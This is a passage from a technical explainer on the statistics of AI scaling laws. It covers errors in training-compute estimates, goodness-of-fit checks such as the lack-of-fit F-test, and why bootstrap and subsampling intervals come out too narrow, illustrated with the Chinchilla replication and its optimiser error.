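The flat range, where difficulty barely changes with task length, weakens the evidence for a sudden change of pace in 2024. In this range, a small change in success rates can move the estimated horizon a long way. The apparent break in May 2024 depended heavily on GPT-4o, whose nine-minute horizon lies in the middle of the range.

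### Errors in training compute

Compute trends have a similar problem. Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, so analysts estimate it, for example from the number of parameters and tokens or from the chips and the length of the training run. The effect of an error in the estimate depends on whether compute is on the x-axis or the y-axis.

Suppose the compute estimates have a standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two, and the errors are independent of everything else. In a plot of compute against release date, compute is the outcome, so the errors move points up and down and cancel on average. If the models would otherwise scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, the errors increase it to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. This makes the standard error of the slope 25% larger but does not bias the slope estimate.

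In a plot of benchmark scores against compute, compute is the predictor, and the same errors bias the slope towards zero. The models with the highest estimated compute tend to be ones whose compute the analyst overestimated, so their scores are lower than that much compute would normally produce. The opposite happens at the low end, and the line becomes too flat. In large samples, the fitted slope approaches

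$$s \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where σₓ is the standard deviation of true log compute among the models and σᵤ is that of the errors. If true compute varies by 1 order of magnitude, the slope is 8% too small. If the analyst looks only at similar models, whose compute varies by 0.3 orders of magnitude, the slope is half its true value. Adding more models of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope.

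A test of "no trend" loses power but remains valid, because shrinking a slope of zero leaves it at zero. An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct the slope by dividing it by the fraction in the formula or by using SIMEX.

Neither calculation covers errors that change over time. If developers disclosed less each year, and analysts' compute estimates drifted from unbiased to half the true value over five years, the fitted growth rate would be too low by 0.06 orders of magnitude a year. That is a fifth of the growth that Sevilla and colleagues found for their 19 unusually large models, and the error would not be visible in the residuals. A laboratory that fits a scaling law to its own training runs avoids these problems because it knows how many parameters and tokens it used.

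## How can one check that a scaling law fits?

Researchers can check a scaling law much more strictly than a capability trend, because a laboratory can repeat its training runs and measure how much the loss varies by chance. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of over 50 studies, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) mention that researchers validate fitted curves with goodness-of-fit metrics. R-squared, the most familiar of these metrics, is one of the least informative.

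### R-squared is high for almost any falling curve

R-squared compares the residuals with the total variation in loss. Researchers train models of very different sizes, which makes the total variation large, so even a bad curve leaves comparatively small residuals.

Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law is exactly true, data are unlimited, and a laboratory measures the loss without noise at five model sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale from 100 million to 10 billion parameters. The losses are 2.61, 2.35, 2.17, 2.06 and 1.98. A parabola in the logarithm of the parameter count fits them with an R-squared of 0.999. But the parabola reaches its minimum at about 19 billion parameters and then rises, so it predicts that models larger than this get worse. At 100 billion parameters it predicts a loss of 2.03, when the true value is 1.89.

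*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) gives an example of a fit that visibly misses some points despite a high R-squared. It fits a single six-parameter law to 116 runs of looped language models, which reuse the same layers several times. R-squared is 0.997, but the largest residual is 0.036 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Fitting each of the four architectures separately, with 20 parameters in total, brings the largest residual below 0.007 nats.

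### Residuals against size, data and their ratio

A plot of the residuals shows where the fitted curve misses the data. A bend in the plot against *N* can mean that the size term has the wrong shape, and a bend against *D* can mean that the data term has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other possible causes of such patterns, including a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture and a problem with the optimiser.

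Plots against *N* and *D* can both look fine when the formula is wrong. Suppose a laboratory trains a small and a large model, each on few and on many tokens, and gets these residuals:

| | Few tokens | Many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Large model | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The residuals average zero for each model size and for each amount of data, but they form a U when plotted against the ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N. They are positive where a small model has many tokens or a large model has few, and negative in between. The Chinchilla formula can't produce this pattern because it adds a term for size to a term for data, so more data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for every model size.

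Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found the same pattern in models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Residuals from the Chinchilla formula rose with *D* for small models and fell with *D* for large ones. Adding an interaction term to the formula would have captured this only with a negative coefficient, which conflicts with the requirement that loss should never rise as *N* or *D* grows. They switched to a formula called the Skaling law:

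$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Their estimate of *k* was 0.41, with a bootstrap standard error of 0.03.

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained language models on simulated hardware that makes random errors. They needed a different correction to the scaling law, and added a squared term in log *N* to its size part. They say that the trends behind this term are also visible in the processed raw data, without any fitted law.

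One can also average residuals by group. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the residuals average −0.006 over the 29 runs of one of the four architectures. A typical residual is 0.011, so the standard error of that average is about 0.002, and the shared law probably misjudges this architecture slightly.

### Comparing the misfit with seed noise

Judging a residual plot by eye is unreliable, because pure noise often seems to have a pattern. The lack-of-fit F-test measures the noise from repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and usually the order of the data. If the curve is right, the average loss at each size should differ from the curve by no more than seed noise would produce.

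The test splits the squared residuals into two parts, one for the distance between each size's average and the curve, and one for the scatter of individual runs around their own average. With *m* seeds at each of *K* sizes and a curve with *p* parameters, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{m\sum_i (\bar{L}_i - \hat{L}_i)^2 \,/\, (K-p)}{\sum_i\sum_j (L_{ij} - \bar{L}_i)^2 \,/\, (K(m-1))}$$

where L̄ᵢ is the average loss at size *i* and L̂ᵢ is the curve's value there.

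Suppose a laboratory trains models of 10 sizes, with three seeds each, and fits a three-parameter curve, a power law plus a constant. Results for the same size have a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds, and the averages for each size differ from the curve by a root mean square of 0.010.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages around the curve | 3 × 10 × 0.010² = 0.0030 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.00043 |
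| Seeds around their averages | 20 × 0.004² = 0.00032 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0.000016 |

*F* is 0.00043/0.000016, or about 27. The 5% critical value is about 2.5, and the p-value is roughly one in a hundred million, so the curve is almost certainly wrong. R-squared is still 0.997 if the variance of the 30 losses is 0.04. Seed noise alone would typically leave a misfit of only 0.002. The test rejects the curve once the misfit exceeds about 0.003.

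The test is exact for curves that are linear in their parameters, if the noise is normal and equally large at every size. For a power law, it is a good approximation when the noise is small. The test can reject a correct formula if the learning rate is badly chosen at one size, because all three seeds there then have a higher loss, which the test counts as misfit. In a related case, McCourt and colleagues found that more refined tuning slightly improved their large models but introduced systematic deviations from typical scaling laws, so they kept the simpler settings.

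### When a real misfit is too small to matter

With enough seeds, the F-test will reject almost any formula, since no simple formula is exactly right. Whether the misfit matters depends on what the law is for.

A misfit of 0.010 can be judged by converting it into compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would need about 8% more compute to lower its loss by 0.010, if size and data grow together. At Chinchilla's own scale, where much less reducible loss remains, the same improvement takes about 45% more compute. A misfit that hardly matters for small models could therefore change a decision about a large one. A misfit of 0.010 would also matter to a laboratory choosing between two training methods whose losses differ by 0.005.

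A test can also miss a misfit that matters, and this is more likely when the seed noise is large. Published measurements of that noise differ widely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports results for models of eight sizes, each trained with four seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss averaged between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the test set, so the 0.004 in the example is realistic. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) reports variation of up to 2% of the loss. For a loss of 2.5, that is 0.05, and with that much noise a test with three seeds per size would almost never detect a misfit of 0.010.

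Repeated seeds are uncommon in scaling studies because every repeat uses compute that could have gone to a run at another size. Ajroldi and colleagues used the same seed and data order unless they specified otherwise. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, ran three seeds for each setting but reported only the lowest loss, which discards the scatter between seeds that the F-test needs.

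Two seeds per setting can be enough to estimate the noise if there are many settings. For each error rate, McCourt and colleagues trained 52 combinations of model size and training length twice each, which gives 52 degrees of freedom for the estimate. A laboratory could also repeat only its small, cheap models, but it would then have to assume that large models vary by the same amount. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* and found that results vary enough between seeds that several small models are sometimes more useful than one large one.

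van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, offer a rare public collection with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, but a few runs were outliers. A single outlier can inflate the noise estimate enough to hide a real misfit, so it is worth looking at the individual runs before calculating *F*.

### Comparison with a flexible regression

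Without repeated runs, a flexible regression can replace the size averages. It assumes only that loss changes smoothly with *N* and *D*. If it predicts runs left out of the fit much better than the formula does, the data contain a pattern that the formula misses.

In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues tried this on the 240 reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula, a small neural network, and a kernel regression, which predicts each loss mainly from runs with similar *N* and *D*. They fitted each method to 80% of the runs, scored it on the other 20%, and averaged the scores over 20 random splits. The mean squared error of both flexible methods was nearly half that of the formula, so the typical error was almost 30% smaller. On one of the researchers' own data sets, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times as large as that of the flexible methods.

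They also fitted a separate curve in *D* for each model size in the Chinchilla data. This reduced the mean squared error from 0.00048 to 0.00008, but the separate curves have many more parameters in total, as they acknowledge. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across sizes, whereas the Chinchilla formula uses one value for all of them. Some of that variation must be noise, because each curve was fitted to only a few runs.

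The better fit made little difference to the advice on how to allocate compute. The best model size grew as C^0.482 under the neural network and as C^0.513 under the formula. For a thousandfold increase in compute, that means 28 or 35 times as many parameters. The advice depends on the model size at which each IsoFLOP curve is lowest, and an error that shifts the whole curve up or down doesn't change that size.

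Barkeshli and colleagues suggest using a neural network instead of the formula to find compute-optimal sizes. The results support this only within the range of the data. In a random split, the runs left out lie among the runs used for fitting, so the scores measure interpolation. Far outside that range, their kernel regression returns to the average loss of the runs it was fitted to. The network behaved oddly near the edges of the data, and they had to cut off those parts by hand.

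Comparing a scaling law with only one other curve gives much weaker evidence that it fits. Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law plus a constant with an exponential plus a constant for curves in one variable. The power law's mean squared error was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This rules out the exponential, but many other curves could fit just as well.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows that two formulas can fit the same data well but imply different irreducible losses. For 117 models trained on computer code, the Chinchilla formula had a mean relative error of 1.03% and implied an irreducible loss of about 0.22. A formula with nine parameters had a mean relative error of 0.82% and implied an irreducible loss of zero.

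### Error on larger runs

Most scaling laws exist to predict models larger than any in the fit, so the most relevant check is to fit the law without the largest runs and then predict their loss. When Ajroldi and colleagues left out their 1.7-billion-parameter models, the root-mean-square error on those models was 0.0174 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 for the Skaling law. Unlike R-squared, this check gives an error in units of loss at a model size the fit did not include.

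It is still a fairly easy test, since the largest model in the fit had 983 million parameters, and studies of extrapolation error go much further. The held-out losses are also not independent. Ajroldi and colleagues obtained the losses for different amounts of data by branching off longer runs, so the losses of models that share most of their training can deviate in the same direction by chance. They also mention the Chinchilla formula's poor predictions for the 1.7-billion-parameter models before they introduce the Skaling law, so these runs may have influenced their choice of formula. But they took the Skaling law from earlier work that had found a similar value of *k*, which makes it less likely that they chose it to suit these runs.

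### What published studies disclose

Outsiders can run these checks only if researchers publish their losses. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and tallied what each provided.

| Provided in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
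| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

For two-thirds of the papers, a reader can't plot the residuals without reconstructing the data, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. Li and colleagues say that most of the papers report no meaningful validation of the law. Their table lists roughly 24 of the 51 as validated, mostly by predicting larger models. They name only four that used confidence intervals and goodness-of-fit measures. Their checklist for future studies covers how the researchers judged whether the law was correct, but not repeated seeds.

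Li and colleagues also refitted laws to their own models, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the choice of runs could determine the estimated optimal number of tokens per parameter. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10²² FLOP, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Refitting to subsets like these takes little compute and can reveal a problem even when the average residual is small.

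### Tests for a different kind of power law

Some papers on scaling laws cite a well-known goodness-of-fit test that doesn't apply to scaling laws. The test, from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009), checks whether a set of values could be random draws from a power-law distribution, in which the probability of a value falls as a power of its size. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* applies a similar test to the number of papers that each author in a research field has written.

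Both tests use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. In a scaling study, researchers measure losses at model sizes they chose, so the losses are not draws from a distribution of this kind. Training more small models would change the distribution of the losses even if the law stayed the same. Barkeshli and colleagues cite Clauset, Shalizi and Newman when discussing how accurate power-law fits are, but the comparisons they run are between regressions.

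Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms before fitting, citing *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. But for regression, logarithms are suitable if the noise is proportional to the loss. Even then, a power law plus a constant remains curved on a log-log plot.

Part of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's method carries over to regression. They simulate many data sets from the fitted distribution, refit the distribution to each one, and count how often the simulated misfit is larger than the real one. For a scaling law, an analyst can simulate many sets of losses by adding realistic seed noise to the fitted curve, refit the law to each set, and compare the misfits in the same way. This avoids the F-test's approximation for power laws and works for fits that use the Huber loss, but it still needs an estimate of the seed noise.

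## How are intervals on scaling exponents computed, and what makes them too narrow?

Refitting a scaling law to simulated losses also shows how precisely the data determine its exponents. But few labs have measured the seed noise that the simulation needs, so most published intervals come from methods that estimate the noise from the runs used in the fit.

### Standard errors from the curvature of the fit

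Near the best fit, the sum of squared residuals (SSR) has the shape of a bowl. If the bowl is steep along α, even a small change in α makes the fit noticeably worse, so the data determine α precisely. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the parameters with the lowest SSR and estimate the noise variance as σ̂² = SSR/(n − p), for *n* runs and *p* parameters.
2. Work out how much each predicted value changes when each parameter changes slightly, and put these derivatives in a matrix *J* with one row per run.
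3. Calculate σ̂²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

For five parameters and 240 runs, moving α one standard error from its best-fit value and refitting the other four parameters raises the sum of squared residuals (SSR) by one part in 235, or about 0.4%. Holding the other four fixed makes the SSR rise much faster and the interval much narrower, because changes in *A* and *E* can no longer offset most of the change in α.

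The method assumes that the curve has the right functional form, that the runs are independent, that the noise has the same spread at every size, and that the optimiser has found the minimum of the fitting objective.

It is a poor match for the Huber loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues minimised instead of the SSR:

$$\text{Huber}_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \delta/2) & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

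Here *r* is the residual in the logarithm of the loss, and δ is 0.001. At a loss of 2.5, that is a difference of 0.0025, which is within ordinary seed noise. Many runs therefore fall in the linear part of the Huber loss, which has almost no curvature, so the curvature of the fitting objective around its minimum depends mainly on the few runs closest to the fitted curve. Corrected formulas exist, but most researchers who use the Huber loss resample their data instead.

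Some quantities of interest combine several parameters. The exponent for the best model size is a = β/(α+β), and its approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) \approx \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta) - 2\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha,\beta)}{(\alpha+\beta)^4}$$

If the refitted Chinchilla exponents α and β each have a standard error of 0.02, the standard error of *a* is 0.020 when their errors are uncorrelated, 0.014 when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.024 when it is −0.5. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) leaves out the covariance term when it combines two measured exponents into a third. This is reasonable if the two errors are uncorrelated, but the errors in α and β from a single fit are usually correlated.

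### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood interval does not assume that the bowl is symmetric. The analyst fixes α at some value, say 0.30, refits the other parameters, and records the lowest SSR. After repeating this for many values of α, the analyst keeps those that satisfy

$$n \ln\frac{SSR(\alpha)}{SSR_{\min}} < 3.84$$

Applying the likelihood-ratio test from earlier to each value of α in turn gives a confidence interval. With 240 runs, the 95% interval contains every α for which the sum of squared residuals is within 1.6% of its minimum. The interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other, or have no upper limit.

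The method still needs independent, normally distributed errors, the right curve, and an optimiser that is reliable at every value of α. If the optimiser stops before converging at α = 0.30, the SSR there is too high, and the interval wrongly excludes 0.30.

### Resampling whole runs

The ordinary bootstrap resamples whole runs with replacement, so each run's model size, amount of data and loss stay together, and refits the scaling law to each resample. The interval comes from the standard deviation of the refitted exponents or from their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

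Unlike the curvature method, this method works when the noise differs between model sizes. The analyst can calculate *a* from α and β in each refit, which automatically accounts for the covariance between them.

One drawback of resampling runs is that it changes the mix of model sizes, which the laboratory chose deliberately. McCourt and colleagues resampled the runs for each of their error rates 1,500 times. Only four of their 104 runs used the largest model, so if all the runs entered the fit, about 1.7% of resamples would include none of those four. Such a resample lacks the best evidence about large models, and its exponents can be far off. They point out that this makes their intervals wider than they should be.

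An interval can be too narrow if its calculation treats runs as independent when they are not. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* estimates an exponent for how much each extra pass through a looped model's layers is worth, at 0.46 with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Its bootstrap resamples 24 groups of runs, each sharing a compute budget and an architecture, instead of the 116 individual runs. This keeps the interval from being too narrow if the runs in a group deviate from the law in the same direction. With only 200 resamples, however, each end of the interval depends on about five refits, so the ends are somewhat noisy.

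### The wild bootstrap

Barkeshli and colleagues used a method that leaves the model sizes alone and redraws only the noise. For each of their curves in a single variable, they proceeded as follows:

1. Fit the curve from 40 starting points, keep the best fit, and calculate the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and add the result to the fitted value at the same size.
3. Refit the curve to these artificial losses.
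4. Repeat 4,000 times, then calculate the interval from the refitted values.

Each residual stays with the model size it came from, so the noise can be larger at some sizes than at others. Every redraw also includes the largest model. But the method assumes that the residuals are independent noise around the correct curve.

The residuals are also smaller on average than the true noise, because the curve was fitted to the same data. With eight sizes and three parameters, the residuals have about 5/8 of the true noise variance, which makes the interval about 21% too narrow unless the analyst enlarges the residuals first. The procedure that Barkeshli and colleagues describe does not enlarge them. Eight residuals have only 256 possible combinations of signs, so most of the 4,000 redraws would be repeats.

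They converted the refits into an interval with the BCa method (bias-corrected and accelerated), which shifts the percentiles used as endpoints if the refits are off-centre or skewed. For example, if 60% of the refitted exponents lie below the original estimate and they aren't skewed, a 95% interval runs from the 7.3rd to the 99.3rd percentile instead of the 2.5th to the 97.5th. This improves the interval's position but can't make up for noise missing from the residuals.

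They discarded refits that failed. A few failures do no harm, but if the optimiser tends to fail on unusual data sets, discarding those refits removes extreme estimates and narrows the interval.

### Refitting to subsamples

Some researchers refit the law to random subsamples drawn without replacement, often 80% or 90% of the runs, and use percentiles of the fitted exponents as the interval. Without a correction, these intervals are much too narrow.

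An exponent estimated from *n* runs behaves roughly like an average of *n* contributions, one from each run. If the contributions have variance *s²*, the true standard error is s/√n. Now take a share *f* of the runs, or *fn* runs, without replacement. The variance of the subsample's average around the full average is

$$\frac{s^2}{fn}\,(1-f) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

The factor 1 − f is there because a subsample that contains nearly all the runs can't differ much from the full set. The refits therefore scatter by

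$$\text{scatter} = \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{f}-1}$$

For example, the average of five losses, 2.51, 2.52, 2.53, 2.54 and 2.55, has a standard error of 0.0071. Leaving out one loss at a time gives averages of 2.535, 2.5325, 2.53, 2.5275 and 2.525. Their standard deviation is 0.0035, exactly half the standard error.

| Share of runs in each refit | Scatter without replacement, relative to the true standard error | Scatter with replacement |
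|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The problem is clearest in the last row, where each refit uses all the runs, drawn without replacement. Every refit gives the same answer, so the interval has zero width no matter how precise the data are.

Multiplying each refit's deviation from the full-data estimate by √(f/(1−f)), where *f* is the fraction of runs in each subsample, corrects the interval's width. The factor is 2 for 80% subsamples and 3 for 90%. Statisticians call this the delete-*d* jackknife, where *d* is the number of runs left out. Without the correction, a nominal 90% interval from 90% subsamples covers the true value only about 42% of the time, and a nominal 80% interval from 80% subsamples about 48% of the time, even if everything else is right.

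Statistical theory has long included a rescaling step. In the subsampling intervals that *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) analyses, the scaling depends on how fast the estimator converges, a rate the analyst can estimate if it is unknown. But the usual scaling, which multiplies the scatter by √f, where f is the subsample's share of the data, is meant for small f. For 80% subsamples, it would shrink the scatter further, to 0.45 of the true standard error.

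### An example from 2026

The uncorrected version is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fits a law for looped models that also route each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In this law, looping acts like adding parameters, up to a limit. The coefficient κ₁ sets the limit, κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to approach the limit, and θ sets how strongly both grow as the model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

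They drew 90% of their observations without replacement, refitted the law, and repeated this 100 times. They report the 5th and 95th percentiles as 90% bootstrap confidence intervals. By the formula above, the deviations should be three times as large.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Published 90% interval | After multiplying deviations by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁ | 0.3682 | 0.3658 to 0.3723 | 0.361 to 0.381 |
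| κ₂ | 1.4037 | 1.3896 to 1.4243 | 1.361 to 1.466 |
| θ | 0.3286 | 0.3183 to 0.3350 | 0.298 to 0.348 |

The corrected intervals are still fairly narrow, so this mistake alone doesn't undermine the paper's main findings. Chen and colleagues also found that all 100 refits of the law led to the same recommended model design, and took this as evidence of robustness. This evidence is weak because every refit reused 90% of the data and the recommended design could come only from a coarse grid.

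Chen and colleagues cite the original Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, as a precedent for their procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues report the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval, and write that "80% of the dataset is sampled 100 times". They don't say whether they sampled with replacement. The intervals should be about 12% too wide if they did, and half the correct width if they didn't.

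Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways, so this ambiguity affects three intervals. One method finds the model size at the lowest point of the IsoFLOP curve for each of nine compute budgets, then fits a power law to those nine sizes. It gave *a* = 0.49, with an interval of 0.462 to 0.534. If the sampling was without replacement, the corrected interval would be 0.43 to 0.58.

### Several losses from one run

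A training run can provide many losses, because researchers can save checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way and evaluate each one. But an unlucky random seed can affect all the checkpoints of a run. If each run supplies *k* losses whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is larger than for independent losses by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 10 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.9 between them inflates the variance by a factor of 9.1, so an interval that treats the checkpoints as separate runs is about three times too narrow.

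This applies to parameters that depend on comparisons between runs, such as the exponent for model size. The exponent for data can behave differently, because an error that raises all of a run's losses by the same amount cancels when the analyst compares early and late checkpoints of that run. In both cases, the remedy is to resample whole runs with all their checkpoints.

Chen and colleagues fitted their final law to more than 1,000 losses, but the grid of runs they list has 3 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 450 settings. Some settings must therefore have supplied several losses, and checkpoints from the same run are a likely source. If each run supplied about 2.2 losses with a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for κ₁, κ₂ and θ would be too narrow by a further factor of about 1.4. Correlation within runs affects these coefficients because the numbers of loops and experts vary only between runs.

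The first of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper has a similar problem. Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed the loss curves of their training runs and picked the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values. They then fitted a power law to these points. Neighbouring points often come from the same run, so they contain far less information than 1,500 separate experiments would. The interval for *a*, 0.488 to 0.502, is about a fifth as wide as the one from the IsoFLOP curves. If the resampling treated the points as independent, that would help explain why the interval is so much narrower.

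### Optimisers that stop too soon

Every resampling method assumes that each refit reaches its own best parameters. Analysts often start each refit from the original solution (a warm start) to save time. This is harmless if the optimiser converges, but if it stops after a step or two, every refit stays close to the original solution and the interval is narrow regardless of the data.

Minimising the average of the Huber losses instead of their sum can cause this. The same parameter values minimise both, but optimisers stop when a step no longer improves the objective by more than a fixed tolerance. Because the average is much smaller than the sum, the optimiser can stop before it reaches the minimum.

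Suppose a typical residual is 0.005 in log loss. With δ = 0.001, its Huber loss is 0.0000045, so the average over 240 runs is 0.0000045 and the sum is about 0.001. By default, the L-BFGS-B optimiser in the Python library SciPy stops when a step lowers an objective of this size by less than about 0.000000002, which is 0.0002% of the sum but 0.05% of the average. When fitting a scaling law, the objective has long, shallow valleys in which many small improvements add up to a large change in the parameters, so minimising the average with the default threshold can leave the fit far from the minimum.

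### The Chinchilla intervals

This happened to the third method in the Chinchilla paper, which fitted the five-parameter formula directly. It gave a = 0.46, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The interval is only 0.001 wide and doesn't contain the estimate.

Hoffmann and colleagues didn't publish their losses, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed them from a figure that showed the runs as coloured points. They got each run's model size and compute from the point's position in the figure's file, and its loss by matching the point's colour against the colour scale. The scale has only 256 colours, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs this way and dropped five that had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter.

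They minimised the same Huber loss with the same δ, and took the standard errors below from 4,000 bootstrap refits. The more precise versions of the original estimates come from comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file.

| Parameter | Original estimate | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
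| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.5126 | 0.018 |

An 80% interval is 2.56 standard errors wide. With a standard error of 0.018, the width is 0.046, 46 times that of the published interval. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 46², or 2,116, times the 240 runs used for this estimate. That is about 508,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500. Besiroglu and colleagues give a figure of 600,000 because they round 46 up to 50. Their text also multiplies 2,116 by 240, but gives the result as 600,000.

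Drawing subsamples without replacement could explain a factor of two, but not 46. After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained the rest. The team had averaged the Huber losses instead of summing them, and the optimiser had stopped early. This affected both the original fit and the bootstrap refits, so the estimates were wrong and the interval around them was far too narrow.

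Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the third method recommended smaller models than the other two. They attributed this to a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best model size, combined with the low weight the Huber loss gave their smaller runs. But most of the disagreement disappears when the optimiser converges. The refit's 80% interval for *a*, 0.49 to 0.54, is compatible with the other two methods' estimates of 0.50 and 0.49.

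A separate problem is that the Chinchilla paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is the exponent on the number of training tokens, which is very large, even this small change affects the predicted loss. At 100 billion tokens, rounding multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or 1.13, which raises the predicted loss by about 0.04, several times more than typical seed noise. Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit between the published formula and the data, although the unrounded parameters still fit significantly worse than the refit.

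These errors change the advice about training. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original parameters imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The exact ratio depends on the compute budget and on rounding. For the budget used to train Chinchilla, the formula for the best model size gives these results:

| Parameters used | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
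|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 41 billion | 59 |
| Refit | 73 billion | 18 |

The refit almost exactly reproduces Chinchilla's size of 70 billion parameters. The faulty fit had little effect on Chinchilla itself, because Hoffmann and colleagues considered sizes from 40 to 70 billion and chose the top of that range. But other researchers reused the faulty coefficients. For instance, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used them to calculate how much smaller a model should be if many people will use it.

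Including the five runs dropped from the refit raises the standard error of *a* from 0.018 to 0.032 and that of β from 0.02 to 0.054. Removing runs because they fit badly narrows the interval, but the exclusion is easier to defend here because the five runs also had the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters, far from any ratio a developer would choose.

### What the replication's p-values assume

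Besiroglu and colleagues tested the original parameters in two ways. The first test measures how far apart the two sets of estimates are, relative to their uncertainty:

$$\chi^2 = (\mu-\nu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu-\nu)$$

Here μ is the vector of the five original parameters and ν is the vector of the five refitted ones. Both use the logarithms of *A*, *B* and *E*. Σ is the covariance matrix of the 4,000 bootstrap refits. The p-value for the unrounded original parameters is below 10⁻⁴⁸.

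That number is far too precise to take literally. It is valid only if the estimates follow a normal distribution even far into the tails, which 4,000 refits can't confirm. It also requires that the runs are independent, that the reconstructed losses are accurate, and that the 240 runs are a random subset of the original ones.

If the 240 runs are a random subset, the test is conservative, because two fits that share data should agree more closely than two independent ones. If the refit used 60% of the original runs, then by the subsampling formula the difference between the two fits should have a standard deviation of only 0.63 times the refit's standard error, but the test uses the full standard error.

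Individually, only *E* and β differ significantly, each by roughly four or five standard errors. The joint p-value is much smaller because the errors in the five estimates are strongly correlated. The bootstrap refits fall in a narrow band, and the original parameters lie well outside it.

The second test compares how well the two sets of parameters fit the data. It turns the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the residuals, with an adjustable width, and calculates the log-likelihood under each set. The log-likelihood is 837.78 for the unrounded original parameters and 879.77 for the refit. Twice the difference is 84, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. Like the first test, this one needs independent runs and an accurate reconstruction. It also assumes that the residuals follow the distribution implied by the Huber loss.

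The rounded parameters have a log-likelihood of 562.25. Besiroglu and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻²³⁵, but their log-likelihoods imply about 10⁻¹³⁴. Either value is far below any usual threshold for rejecting the rounded parameters.

Neither test could show why the original fit was poor, because a mistake in reading the colours from the figure might also have produced tiny p-values. Borgeaud's explanation and the agreement with the other two methods are better evidence that the reconstruction was sound.

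### Checking a published interval

Some checks need only the published paper, while others need its data and code.

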